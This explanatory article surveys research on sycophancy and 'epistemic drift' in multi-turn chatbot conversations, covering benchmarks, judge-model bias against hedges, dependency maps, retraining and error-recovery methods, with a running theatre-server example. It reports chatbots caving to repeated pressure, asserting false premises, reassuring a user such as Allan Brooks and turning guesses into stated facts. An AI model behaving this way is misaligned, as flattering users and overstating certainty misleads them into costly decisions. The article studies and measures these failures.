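*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) presents SYCON Bench, a test in which 17 models answered in their own words over five turns. It measures how many turns a model holds the expected position (Turn of Flip) and how often it switches sides (Number of Flips). In the debates, the user repeated "I do not agree with your argument" without giving a reason. Qwen2.5-72B held its position for an average of 4.90 turns and switched 0.02 times. The 7-billion-parameter version held for 0.83 turns and switched 2.63 times, so it often switched back after giving in.

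Neither test would find anything wrong in the theatre's conversation, where the chatbot's answer is "the backup" from start to finish.

A newer test distinguishes between a claim made conditionally ("if X") and one stated as fact ("X"). In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and adapts to each reply. A judge model scores every reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false claim in its own voice and without conditions. The table gives the percentage of 100 false-premise questions on which each model had collapsed.

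| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

These figures include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position at the start. They also depend heavily on how the user is simulated. With fixed scripts from SYCON Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on only 20 per cent of the questions within five turns. Few real users would defend a falsehood for 25 turns, so the table shows how models behave under sustained pressure rather than how often they give in to real users.

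In a separate set of conversations about stereotypes, Tang and colleagues recorded whether the model's advice relied on the stereotype. One reply avoided asserting that the people of a country were thieves, but told a traveller to act as if they were. The judge didn't count this as a collapse, which is a good reason to label wording and advice separately. The test can't measure recovery, because each conversation ends at the collapse. It also uses claims known to be wrong, whereas nobody in the theatre knew what was freezing the page.

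*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses gentler conversations, in which a simulated user sends five messages and may cite personal experience or repeat a request. Like the audit above, its rules separate what a model treats as established from what it recommends. With an ordinary prompt, the failure rates for sycophancy were 26 per cent for Grok 4.6, the lowest, 27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test of single answers would have missed them.

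Those rates don't measure how common the problem is, because the team wrote two versions of every scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. The judge also gives each conversation a single score based on its worst turn, so the score doesn't show a gradual rise or a later recovery.

### Confidence from turn to turn

Other researchers measure a model's confidence and compare it with how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, calculate the error separately for each turn. They sort the answers given at turn T into groups with similar confidence, then compute:

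error at turn T = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the number of answers at that turn. If a model gave 100 answers, each with 80 per cent confidence, and 55 were right, the error would be 25 percentage points.

For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the error rose from 6 to 26 points after one persuasive message from the user, and the model became more overconfident. This is close to epistemic drift, since confidence ends up higher than it should be. But calculating the error requires questions with known answers. The researchers also inferred confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which isn't the same as the certainty those words express. For example, a model can assign a high probability to the words "it might be the backup", even though they express uncertainty.

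### Asking a copy of the conversation

An auditor can also ask the chatbot how it regards a claim, but asking may change the rest of the conversation. "Are we sure it's the backup?" brings the doubt back into the conversation, while a reassuring answer, like those Allan Brooks received, becomes part of the transcript. To leave the original conversation unaffected, the auditor can copy the transcript up to a chosen turn, ask the question in the copy and then discard it.

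One way to measure a change of status is to **ask whether the claim is established**, rather than whether it is true, because a guess can be true before anyone has good reason to believe it. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction with a game in which models guess a city from a growing list of clues. After "Asia", "inland", "tropical" and "Southeast Asia", a model might correctly guess Bogor in Indonesia, but many other cities would still fit.

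The researchers asked the models either whether their guess was true or whether the clues were enough to show that it was the only right answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 80 percentage points with the first question and 5 with the second. The difference was smaller for the other three models, and all four are old. Still, "Has anything in this conversation established that the backup causes the freezes?" is probably a better question than "Does the backup cause the freezes?"

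A correct reply doesn't rule out drift. Tang and colleagues checked models' written reasoning at the moment the models gave in to a false premise. That reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half of cases for Claude Sonnet 5. Stated positions and actions can also change independently, as the border-checkpoint experiment showed.

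To test whether the chatbot's advice depends on the guess, the auditor makes two copies of the theatre's conversation and asks in both, "What should we do next?" In one copy, a new message before the question says that the logs show freezes only while the backup is running. If the chatbot recommends buying the server in both copies, with no conditions, it was already treating the guess as confirmed. The comparison works only for advice that ought to change, and a free trial, for example, might be sensible with or without the logs.

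The auditor can compare the conversation with a new one in which they supply the same facts, present the backup as a hypothesis again and ask whether to buy the server. The new conversation must include any real evidence from the old one, but none of the plans built on the guess.

A difference between the two answers can come from the format rather than from drift. Zhang, Yang and colleagues gave models either the original exchange of clues or a summary of it. In a game of twenty questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence that the clues were sufficient was 63 per cent with the original exchange and 13 per cent with the summary. Accuracy changed little across the models and games. An auditor who saw such a drop in a fresh chat could easily mistake it for proof that the long conversation had inflated the model's confidence.

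### Ruling out other explanations

The most important control is a matched conversation in which someone verifies the claim. For example, the developer could add at turn 3 that the page froze only during backups, with everything else kept as similar as possible. The chatbot's "since" at turn 8 would then be mostly justified, and the auditor should not flag it. If the chatbot sounds equally certain in both versions, the evidence has made no difference to how it treats the claim. Comparing the verified version with a fresh chat also gives a rough idea of how much the format alone changes the answer.

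Pulipaka and colleagues make a similar distinction between pressure and evidence. In their example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not change its view because the team lead insists, but it should if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. With the ordinary prompt, models gave in to pressure in 14 to 46 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. The judge never faulted a model for ignoring good evidence. The models may always have updated when the evidence was good, or the scenarios and the judge may have been poor at exposing cases where they didn't.

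Researchers also need to run each conversation more than once. When Hong and colleagues repeated one of their tests with three random seeds, the results for individual questions agreed about 92 to 94 per cent of the time. In the newer test by Pulipaka and colleagues, repeating the conversations changed a model's sycophancy rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. A difference of 4 points between two chatbots could therefore be due to chance.

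Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In debates run by Hong and colleagues, telling Qwen2.5-7B to reason as a person called Andrew increased how long it held its position from 0.83 to 4.02 turns. The same instruction made little difference on questions with false premises. An audit should therefore introduce each hypothesis with several wordings, such as "suppose", "might it be" and "I wonder whether", and report how much the results vary.

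Finally, the auditor should vary the conversation's length without adding anything relevant. Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a clue with an empty exchange in which the model's message is "Is this a valid hint?" and the user's reply is "Yes". In the city game, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's confidence that its guess was true from 52 to 67 per cent.

The question of whether the clues were sufficient resisted this effect but had a different problem. After an empty exchange, Llama 3.1 70B's confidence that they were sufficient fell from 14 to 3 per cent. The evidence hadn't changed, so its confidence shouldn't have either, though the researchers see the drop as a sign that the model was tracking evidence. For Qwen2.5-72B, a real clue lowered this confidence by about as much as an empty exchange did.

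In the theatre's conversation, the equivalent control would add several messages about spelling on the ticket page. If the claim's status rises only when the extra messages build on the backup plan, the length of the conversation isn't the cause.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor runs 50 planning conversations with one chatbot, each lasting 20 turns and beginning with a different unproven hypothesis. In 9 of them, at least one claim comes to be treated as more certain without evidence to justify the change. The drift rate is 9/50, or 18 per cent.

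With so few conversations, the true rate for this kind of conversation could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.18, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval runs from about 10 to 31 per cent. Narrowing it to roughly 5 percentage points either side would take about 230 conversations. Counting every claim separately would enlarge the sample, but claims in the same conversation influence one another, so the result would look more precise than it is.

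The auditor should also report the turn at which each conversation first shifted. If the nine conversations shifted at turns 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 12 and 14, the median is turn 8, but that leaves out the 41 conversations that never shifted. Tang and colleagues include such cases in their average by counting the last turn as the turn of collapse. Here that would give an average of 17.9, which mostly reflects the conversations without drift. It is clearer to say that 6 per cent of all conversations had shifted by turn 6, 14 per cent by turn 10 and 18 per cent by turn 14.

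The recovery rate is the share of drifting conversations in which the chatbot later returns the claim to its proper status. A recovery should count only if the advice changes too, since restoring "might" helps little if the chatbot still recommends buying the server. If three of the nine recover, the rate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 65 per cent. Recoveries that follow a reminder from the user should be counted separately.

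### When the judge dislikes hedges

Reading 50 conversations of 20 turns takes a long time, so researchers often have another model do the labelling. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) shows why this is risky. Its test, EMBER, adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they are correct. Judge models then compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each of four judges accepted.

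| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |

All of these judges except GPT-4-turbo were more likely to accept an answer without a hedge, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", do partly withdraw the answer. But hedges barely changed the accuracy of human judges, which was 87.3 per cent on plain answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones.

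All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they assessed correctness in single answers. A newer model might do better, but a judge with this bias will score "Since the backup is freezing the page, buy a second server" above the same advice with "if" in place of "since". A chatbot that drops its conditions over a conversation would then seem to improve, and training it on those scores would reward it for drifting.

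An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the judge to identify a claim's status instead of rating the reply, and to quote the words that support its label. Testing the judge beforehand on pairs of messages that differ only in a hedge also helps. The judge should detect the difference without treating either message as better written or more helpful.

### How well do people agree?

A judge model is only as trustworthy as the human labels used to check it. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

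κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tang and colleagues had one person label 100 replies, half of which the judge had called collapses. The person and the judge agreed on 88 per cent. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Hong and colleagues found that agreement between people and the judge depended on the task. Kappa was 0.92 in debates, where the model had to defend a stated position, but only 0.63 for false premises hidden in questions. Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with one another about sycophancy. Agreement was 0.60 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

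These figures measure whether a model gave in, not whether a claim was possible, probable or established. Belem and colleagues' work on scientific and medical sentences is closer, because people rated certainty itself. But those raters compared two sentences, while an auditor has to judge a whole conversation and decide what its evidence supports. Two careful people could disagree about turn 6 of the theatre's conversation, for example. At least two people should therefore label a sample independently, and the auditor should publish their agreement on wording, advice and evidence separately.

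Labelling errors can distort the drift rate even when the labeller is fairly good. Suppose only 5 of the 50 conversations in the worked audit had really drifted. A labeller who catches 90 per cent of drifting conversations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would, on average, flag 4.5 of the 5 and 4.5 of the other 45. The total would be nine, as in the audit, giving a measured rate of 18 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. The Wilson interval doesn't allow for this kind of error, but the verified conversations can help to estimate it, because any justified "since" that the labeller flags there is a false alarm.

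## What keeps a hypothesis marked as a hypothesis?

The theatre's developer could have questioned the guess about the backup at turn 2, kept saying that the plan depended on the guess as the plan grew, or gone back to the guess after a new server failed to help. Remedies for drift act at the same three points, and the later ones take more effort because more work already depends on the guess. Lin and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to track which assumptions are tentative, confirmed or discarded, as well as remember what was said.

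### Before anyone uses the premise

A system can list the premises in a message and check each one before it answers. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this caught more false premises but rejected more true ones too. They scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how often false premises turned up in real chats:

expected score = 0.13 × score with false premises + 0.87 × score with true premises

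A method that does 2 points better on false premises gains 0.26, but it loses that gain if it does 0.3 points worse on true premises.

The formula gives equal weight to a needless correction and a missed false premise. That is reasonable for trivia, but a theatre that buys a server because of a misdiagnosed fault loses more than a developer who has to answer one unnecessary question.

Giving the checker more passages or having it reason in writing didn't reliably help. With four retrieved passages, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 68 per cent of the true premises built from an online database, but only 53 per cent when it also reasoned in writing. Llama 3 8B accepted 44 per cent with four passages and 13 per cent with every passage collected for the question.

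These checkers had to label each premise true or false, but a hypothesis needs a third label. Asking the user first, as in the two-phase policy, wouldn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because the developer doesn't know what is freezing the page.

The better response at turn 2 is to record the claim as unconfirmed and carry on. This takes almost no effort, but the claim has to stay marked as unconfirmed for the rest of the conversation.

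### A map of what rests on what

One way to preserve the label is to keep it outside the conversation. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built software that records every claim in a conversation, what it rests on and whether it still stands. A language model reads each message and sorts its content into eight kinds of update. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, then applies those updates to the map. In the theatre's case they might look like this:

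| Update | Possible message | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The page froze at nine." | Adds an observation |
| Hypothesise | "It might be the backup." | Adds a claim and what it rests on |
| Support | "The freezes began the week we installed it." | Adds a reason for the claim |
| Undermine | "It also froze on Tuesday, when the backup was off." | Weakens the claim |
| Revise | "So it isn't the backup." | Marks the claim as abandoned |
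| Expand awareness | "Could the card-payment company be involved?" | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "The log confirms that it's the backup." | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | "Why only on some evenings?" | Opens a question without adding a claim |

Each claim is marked active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. To check a draft reply, the software follows links from the draft's claim to every claim it depends on. The draft passes only if all of these claims, including its own, are active or resolved.

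He and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation in which three engineers investigate failing logins and payments. Part of it concerns Redis, a data store that several of their services share.

| Turn | What happens | Status of "Redis is causing the login failures" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bob reports that connections to Redis are timing out. | Not yet proposed |
| 6 | Carol suggests that the Redis trouble also explains the failed logins. | Active, resting on Bob's report |
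| 7 | Alice notices that the errors say "token expired", which a Redis fault wouldn't cause. | Weakened |
| 9 | Alice says that the two problems are separate. | Abandoned |

Suppose that after turn 9 an assistant drafts "Restart Redis to fix the logins." The software finds that the draft depends on an abandoned claim and flags it. This requires first matching the draft to the right claim, which the method assumes has already been done.

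At turn 6 the same draft would have passed, because the claim was still active. The check catches replies that rely on a premise someone has withdrawn, but in epistemic drift nobody withdraws the premise. The theatre's backup claim would stay active from turn 2 to turn 8, so the letter to the manager would pass.

A stricter rule might let the model state a claim as fact only if the map lists it as observed or resolved. He and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and their example shows how it could fail. At turn 12, Carol suggests the reverse explanation, that failed logins make people's browsers retry and the retries overload Redis. Alice calls this "actually plausible" and explains how it could happen. The map then marks the claim as resolved, which in the paper's terms turns it from a belief into knowledge.

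The engineers are right only because the researchers wrote that fault into the scenario. Nobody checked a log between Carol's suggestion and Alice's agreement. Like the theatre's developer by turn 3, they had only a plausible mechanism and a colleague who liked it. The map also records Carol's summary of an earlier hypothesis as support for it, though this doesn't change the hypothesis's plausibility ranking. To prevent drift, the software would need a rule about what counts as evidence as well as a record of who agreed with what.

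The map is more convincing as a way to keep assumptions attached to decisions. In another invented conversation, a product lead chooses a software library based on three stated assumptions, including that the company hasn't confirmed a plan for long-running documents. The map stores all three with the decision. If the company later confirms the plan, the map's software flags the decision for review but leaves an unrelated conclusion about access rights alone. The request for money that the theatre's manager received didn't list the assumptions behind it.

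### How well the map works

He and colleagues tested the map on two benchmarks in which facts change. In ReviseQA, a model re-evaluates a conclusion after each of seven edits to the facts behind it. In the other, part of MemoryAgentBench, a model reads a long stream of facts and has to give current values. Later entries in the stream replace 35 to 40 per cent of the facts. The table gives percentages for the map and for ordinary retrieval, which searches the conversation for relevant passages.

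| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B, map | GPT-4o, retrieval | GPT-4o, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after each of the first two edits | 35.6 | 54.4 | 50.8 | 62.8 |
| Correct after all seven edits | 14.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Current value of a single fact | 46.3 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Answer that combines several facts | 4.0 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

In these runs, the benchmarks supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from raw text instead, results on ReviseQA changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

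The gain was smaller in long, open-ended conversations, which are closer to ordinary chats. On questions where a premise was revised later in the conversation, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. The map made practically no difference where every premise still stood, with an average score of 0.347, compared with 0.353 for retrieval.

All five models in these tests are at least a generation old. More importantly, the benchmarks measure whether a model answers correctly when the map selects what the model reads, not how often the software flags a bad draft or whether a guess stays marked as a guess.

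Sorting the messages is probably the weakest part. In the engineers' 13-turn conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right updates in a message 63 per cent of the time, the best result of four models. At the four turns where a claim's standing changed or a new possibility came up, its score fell to 30 per cent, and GPT-4o did best with 50. If the sorting model records "it might be the backup" as an observation, the software will preserve the mistake. He and colleagues prove that their check is exact, but only for the map as recorded.

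Answering a question about changed facts from the map needed 97 to 174 tokens of text, compared with up to 114,500 for a whole conversation. But GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to build the map for a stream of about 6,000 tokens, so the map saved tokens overall only after about 16 questions, which a short planning chat might never reach.

The map also helps when a premise is withdrawn, because the software can follow the links upwards and list everything that depended on it. With the correct links supplied, this found the full set of affected steps in all 64 test cases, whereas following the links only one step up found it in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens. For a small project, a plain written list of what depends on what might therefore be enough. Such a list would have shown the teacher who withdrew the claim about doubled retention that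 the £45 price and the grant application needed revisiting.

### Training a model to let go

Developers could also change the model itself. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning after the user supplies new information "contextual inertia". They had GPT-4o compare models' final answers with the replies just before them. The two were usually very similar, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong.

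GPT-4o also traced at least 70 to 90 per cent of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. The sample contained only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. This largely rules out lack of knowledge as the cause, but it also means the percentage doesn't apply to mistakes in general.

Chen and colleagues train on conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the whole request in one message. The model writes several final answers. It earns a reward for a correct one, and a further reward for an answer that the original model would have been likely to write if it had seen everything at once. For an answer of n tokens:

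further reward = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the original model assigns to the next token, given the complete request and the answer so far. The model therefore learns to answer at the end of a long conversation as it would at the start of a new one.

According to Chen and colleagues, this method works better than ordinary fine-tuning, and training on mathematics also improves results in programming. The method does at least as well as teaching a model to wait to answer until it has enough information. They argue that waiting can't help when the user gives a wrong figure first and corrects it after the model has answered.

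The experiments cover tasks where the user supplies or corrects information. It is less clear whether the training would also preserve a "suppose". If the complete request included that word, an answer that kept the condition should receive a higher reward than one that dropped it, but the difference could be tiny. An answer of 101 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, receives a reward of 0.90. If one of those tokens is instead a "since" with a probability of only 0.01, the reward falls to 0.86. Models also strengthen claims when they rewrite a single sentence, so the answers used as the standard may already have lost their hedges.

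### After something goes wrong

An assistant may have drawn many inferences by the time a user rejects its proposal, and the rejection doesn't show which one was wrong. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) present Loci, a method that estimates whether each inference was wrong. Like the study by Lin and colleagues, the paper deals with misreadings of what users want, not unproven claims about the world.

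Loci starts from a list of everything the user might want. Each possibility implies that certain inferences were mistaken, namely those that rule it out. The corruption score of an inference is the total probability of the possibilities it excludes:

score of inference i = Σ b(x), over every x that inference i rules out

Here b(x) is the probability that x is what the user wants, given the inferences so far and the rejection.

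Suppose someone booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." It also correctly records that they want a direct flight and want to pay less than £200. Flight A fits all three inferences, so the assistant proposes it, and the user says no. Four flights remain. If the assistant assigns each inference a 90 per cent probability of being correct and starts with all flights equally likely, it multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 for each inference the flight fits and by 0.1 for each it doesn't.

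| Flight | Before 6 p.m.? | Direct? | Under £200? | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 | 32% |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| E | No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 4% |

The inference about time excludes B, C and E, so its score is 68 per cent. The inference about direct flights excludes only D and scores 32 per cent, and the one about price excludes only E and scores 4 per cent. The scores can add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one inference may be wrong.

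Loci then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, Loci keeps the inferences and resumes the task. If it is above the upper one, Loci removes the suspect inference without prompting the user. If it is between the two, Loci prompts the user to confirm.

With thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent, Loci would ask whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. The user would say no, and Loci would remove that inference. It would then ask about direct flights, which the user would confirm. That rules out D and puts the price inference at about 5 per cent, low enough to keep. These two questions would repair the search without the user having to repeat the budget. With an upper threshold of 60, Loci would remove the time inference without asking, which saves a question but risks discarding something the user said.

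Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on the game of twenty questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the assistant and the user. The table shows the average number of further exchanges the assistant needed after a wrong guess. Checking the latest inference first was the strongest alternative in all four subject areas.

| Subject | Start again | Check the latest inference first | Loci | Reduction from the strongest alternative |
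|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 43.7 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 46% |
| Food | 46.7 | 18.6 | 7.1 | 62% |
| Objects | 56.9 | 23.7 | 10.8 | 54% |
| Places | 20.1 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 79% |

These games are small, with 21 to 37 possible answers each. With Qwen3-8B, Loci needed about half as many exchanges as the strongest alternative.

Always removing suspect inferences or always checking them worked less well in these games, but the best policy depends on how hard it is to recover lost information. In dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, where the simulated user reliably repeated any requirement on request, removing every suspect inference took 2.1 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for Loci with its thresholds and 3.2 for starting again.

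Llama was poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took 21.2 exchanges when Llama selected which inferences to check, compared with 12.5 when Loci selected them and everything else stayed the same. The researchers suggest that whatever caused the original misreading may also distort the diagnosis, and they recommend a separate program for repairs.

Loci needs a list of possibilities that includes the right one, a user whose wishes don't change, reliable answers to its questions, and a visible failure. The theatre has none of these at the outset. One could list possible causes of the freezes and check the server logs instead of asking the user. But nobody would reject the backup theory until the theatre had bought the second server and the page had frozen again.

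### What a user can do

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't install a dependency map, but they can adopt habits that imitate parts of one. Related experiments support some of these habits better than others.

| Habit | What researchers have tested | How that differs from the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Restate a premise with its status | Repeating instructions and goals, which often helped but didn't fully restore performance | The tests repeated requests, not doubts |
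| Ask what would refute the claim | Asking a small model to locate its own misreadings, which it did badly | The model looked for past errors and didn't propose a new test |
| Open a new conversation | Starting again after a failure, which was slow in guessing games and competitive in booking dialogues | The restarted assistant kept only the rejected answer, while a user can bring facts along |
| Check an outside source | Giving models documents to check premises, with mixed results | The model did the checking, not the user |

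A user can briefly restate that a hypothesis is unconfirmed and ask what relies on it, for example, "We still don't know that the backup causes the freezes. Which parts of the plan assume it does?" The question matters more than the reminder, because a chatbot can agree with a reminder and leave the plan unchanged.

Asking what would refute a claim gives the user something to check outside the conversation. Asking whether the claim is true may bring only reassurance, as it did when Allan Brooks kept asking for a reality check. For the theatre, the obvious test is whether the backup was running at nine. If the backup causes the freezes, it must have been running then. If it doesn't, suppose there is a one-in-six chance that it was running anyway. Starting from even odds, a yes would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, and a no would refute the theory.

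The chatbot can suggest the test, but the developer should read the schedule themselves. Llama diagnosed its own games poorly, which is one reason not to let a model judge its own guess, although newer models may do better.

Starting a new conversation removes the plans that made the guess look settled. This option is most attractive when the facts fit in a paragraph. The developer could type out the theatre's facts in a minute, but someone forty messages into a grant application would lose a lot of good work. The new conversation helps only if its first message presents the backup as a guess.

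Checking an outside source is the only one of the four habits that can add evidence. The other three can at best return the claim to the level of confidence that the existing evidence supports. For the theatre, the outside source is its own server log, not an article about how backups can lock a database.

### Checking when a guess begins to matter

People who use a chatbot to brainstorm may find constant labels and requests for evidence frustrating. Someone collecting ideas for a school play doesn't need to be asked for evidence for each one, and an assistant that interrupts a series of "what ifs" to label every step defeats the purpose of brainstorming. People would also learn to skip the warnings if they appeared constantly.

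One proposal is to leave guesses alone until they begin to carry advice or action. That is the third step on the ladder from supposition to stated fact. A rough rule is to check when:

chance that the check changes the plan × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the backup isn't to blame, and that if it isn't, the schedule would show this half the time. Installing the second server takes 16 working hours. Checking the schedule takes a minute and would save an average of 3.2 hours (0.4 × 0.5 × 16). During a brainstorm there is no loss to avoid, so the rule doesn't require a check.

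In the theatre's conversation, the chatbot could answer without a caveat at turns 2 and 4. At turn 6, or at the latest when the developer asks for a letter to the manager, it would add: "This assumes that the backup causes the freezes, which nobody has checked. The schedule will show whether it was running at nine." It could still write the letter, but it would state the assumption there too.

Neither He and colleagues nor Morosini and colleagues tested this kind of trigger. The dependency map checks replies regardless of the stakes. Loci asks selectively, but it selects by how likely an inference is to be wrong, and it starts only after a failure. Lin and colleagues similarly advise asking only about details that would change the answer, but their advice concerns what the user wants. The case for checking at the point of action therefore rests on the arithmetic rather than on an experiment.

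Some systems can more easily recognise when a hypothesis needs checking. When an agent is about to send an email, spend money or change someone's access rights, the software can pause it and list the unconfirmed claims behind the action. A chat has no clear event to trigger that check. "A second server would fix this" could be an idle thought or a recommendation, and a chatbot that already treats a suspected cause as fact may not notice that there is anything to check.

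A late check can also come after the user is too convinced to act on it. This may have been true of Allan Brooks by the time ChatGPT produced its first draft of a warning to a security agency, which would have triggered such a check.
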